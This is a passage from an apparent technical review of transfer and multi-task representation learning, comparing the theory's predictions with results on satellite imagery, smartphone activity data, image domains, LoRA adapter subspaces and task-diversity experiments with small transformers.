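| FLAIR-2 | 0.49 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 34.4 | 2.0 |
| TimeMatch | 0.27 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 72.3 | 13.4 |

TimeMatch has the lowest overlap and by far the largest gain from new directions, which fits the prediction well. The other four datasets show no clear pattern. Across the 15 model-dataset pairs for MADOS, PASTIS and FLAIR-2, the correlation between overlap and the advantage of full fine-tuning is about +0.3, whereas a negative correlation would fit the theory. With only 15 points, this could easily be chance.

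The overlap is also an imperfect stand-in for the distance in the theory, because it reflects the change that training happened to make, whereas the radius δ_0 describes the smallest change that would give a good representation. On MADOS, fine-tuning the model CROMA reduced the overlap to 0.55, but adjusting only its singular values scored slightly higher (64.4 against 63.6), so most of the change from fine-tuning was evidently unnecessary. LoRA's results suggest the same, since they were within about 1.5 points of full fine-tuning on every dataset in the table.

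These experiments apply different kinds of fine-tuning to a single pretrained model, so they do not test AdaptRep's more specific claim that source training should itself allow for adaptation. The ConvAI2 experiment with Meta-LoRA compared two kinds of source training, but it did not measure the distance between task representations, and the differences it found may have been due to chance.

### Recognising activity from smartphone data

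Tian and colleagues tested their methods on recordings from smartphones carried by 30 volunteers. Each volunteer is a separate task, in which the learner must distinguish walking or standing from sitting or lying using 561 variables computed from the phone's sensors. Each volunteer has between 281 and 409 observations, half used for training and half for testing. The table gives the average test error in per cent over 100 random splits, for three values of k, the number of features.

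| Method | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate logistic regressions | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| One regression for everyone | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Group lasso (selects the same variables for all tasks) | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Joint fit, frozen representation | 1.62 | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| Duan and Wang's method | 2.12 | 1.77 | 1.68 |
| Penalised joint fit | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| Spectral method | 1.85 | 1.47 | 1.50 |

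The penalised joint fit, which lets each volunteer's subspace move, had the lowest error at k = 5 and k = 10. At k = 15, the frozen representation matched it, which agrees with the earlier argument that extra features can largely substitute for adaptation. The gains are small. With about 170 test observations per volunteer, reducing the error from 1.66 to 1.25 per cent means going from 2.8 mistakes to 2.1.

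The theory guarantees doing no worse than single-task learning only when a task has more training examples than variables. Here each task has at most about 200 examples for 561 variables, so the guarantee does not apply, and methods designed to avoid negative transfer did not always do so. The spectral method did worse than separate regressions at k = 5, and Duan and Wang's method did worse at every k.

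Tian and colleagues do not estimate h for the volunteers. The penalised fit succeeded and a single regression for everyone failed, which suggests that the tasks are similar but not identical. However, a penalty can also help by reducing overfitting when data are this scarce. The test data come from the same 30 people as the training data, so the experiment does not test transfer to a new person.

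### Features that vary between image domains

In an earlier experiment, Zhong, Pan and Lei (2024) looked for approximate sharing directly in images. Their paper, *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features*, assumes that the weight of each feature varies between domains, such as photographs and sketches. The weights of invariant features vary least, those of approximately shared features vary somewhat more, and those of environmental features vary so much that the features are of no use on average. In their theory, a learner should keep the invariant and approximately shared features, then fine-tune on the target with a penalty on predictions that use any others.

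Their practical method, ProjectionNet, separates the three kinds of features by training two predictors. One predicts the label from the invariant and approximately shared features, and the other predicts the domain from the approximately shared and environmental features. The next table gives percentage accuracy on domains unseen in training, without fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | ProjectionNet, invariant features | ProjectionNet, with approximately shared features |
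|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 70.4 | 71.6 | 72.3 |
| PACS | 85.2 | 81.6 | 81.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.9 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| VLCS | 78.6 | 77.3 | 78.0 |

Adding the approximately shared features changed accuracy by less than one point on every dataset, and by 0.2 points on average, which is little support for treating them as a separate kind of feature. DiWA, which only averages the weights of several trained networks, did better overall, at 72.2 per cent compared with 70.9. This comparison is not a decisive test of the theory, because in the theory the main benefit comes from fine-tuning. The distance between domains is again inferred from the labels on the datasets.

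### More source tasks

Kaushik and colleagues varied the number of adapters from which they extracted the Mistral subspace, and tested it on the nine held-out tasks. The Rouge-L score rose from 55.8 with 50 adapters to 66.1 with 150, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450. The gap to the original adapters fell from 17.9 points to 1.4, with nearly all the improvement coming before 250. This matches the theory, which predicts that extra tasks improve the common subspace until most of the remaining error comes from each task's own deviation from it. The comparison does not include Mistral without an adapter, so it is hard to say how much the subspace contributes to each score.

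In one controlled experiment, training on more tasks did not always improve few-shot transfer. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small transformers on 1 to 16 arithmetic tasks and then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of a new task, which was to find the predecessor of a number. Accuracy on the new task was 0.3 per cent after training on four tasks, 72 per cent after eight and 21 per cent after sixteen.

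The large jump came mainly from one task, finding a number's successor. Removing it from the set of eight reduced accuracy from 72 to 17 per cent. In the linear theory, transfer also depends heavily on one source task when only that task uses a direction the target needs. Accuracy fell at sixteen tasks partly because Meng and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, so each task received less. Doubling the total raised accuracy to 36 per cent, still half the accuracy reached with eight tasks.

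Frozen features improved more steadily as the number of training tasks grew. Meng and colleagues trained linear predictors on these features for tasks outside the training set. The share of variance explained rose from 0.20 with one arithmetic task to 0.37 with sixteen. For properties of permutations, it rose from 0.21 to 0.30, though an untrained network already reached 0.215.

On the permutation tasks, the gain from pretraining depended on the learning rate used for fine-tuning. The pretrained network beat a randomly initialised one by 11.7 points at a low rate, but by only 3.0 points at a rate 30 times higher. A low rate keeps the weights close to their initial values, so a poor initialisation does more harm. Comparing the networks at a single learning rate can therefore give a misleading estimate of the transfer gain.

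Meng and colleagues also measured how similar the networks' internal representations were. Pairs of networks trained on mathematically related properties had a similarity of 0.138, compared with 0.090 for other pairs. When each network learned four properties, similarity did not rise consistently with the number of related pairs. The researchers measured similarity and transfer in separate experiments, so the results do not show whether one predicts the other.

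### Where the benefit of transfer ends

The theory predicts that the gain from source tasks falls as the distance grows, until a learner would do as well without them. Simulations confirm this. Tian and colleagues raised the distance, h, from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. A representation fitted jointly and then frozen was much better than single-task regression at small h and worse at large h, while the adaptive methods levelled off near the single-task error. Datta, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization*, varied the share of the coefficients' variance that lies in the common subspace and found that both the estimate of that subspace and the predictions on new tasks depend on this share.

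The simulated tasks in both studies come from the linear model that the theory assumes, as do those in the hard case for frozen training and in the simulations with up to 80 per cent outliers. Such experiments can expose an error in a proof or a bound too loose to be useful, but they don't test whether real tasks resemble the model, because their results would be the same if no real tasks did.

The closest test on trained networks is by Magakyan and colleagues, who found that joint training helped a simple list task more when the other tasks' adapters were more similar. They measured both distance and benefit, but only for one target task, and they did not look for the distance at which the benefit vanishes. Other studies give only indirect evidence of that point. Tian and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Raghu and colleagues that pretraining on ImageNet offered little help with medical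 images. Turkoglu and colleagues found that pretraining gave only small gains on two satellite benchmarks, for burn scars and floods, and therefore left both out of their main comparison. In both cases, it is unclear whether the tasks were too distant or were easy to learn from their own data.

These studies leave several more specific predictions untested on real data. In the linear theory, the distance at which transfer stops helping shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_T, so four times as many target examples should halve it. Testing this would require measuring the distance from source data first, then fine-tuning on target samples of several sizes to find where training from scratch catches up. No one in this literature has compared AdaptRep on real tasks with a frozen representation that is allowed more features, an alternative that AdaptRep's own hardest example does not rule out.
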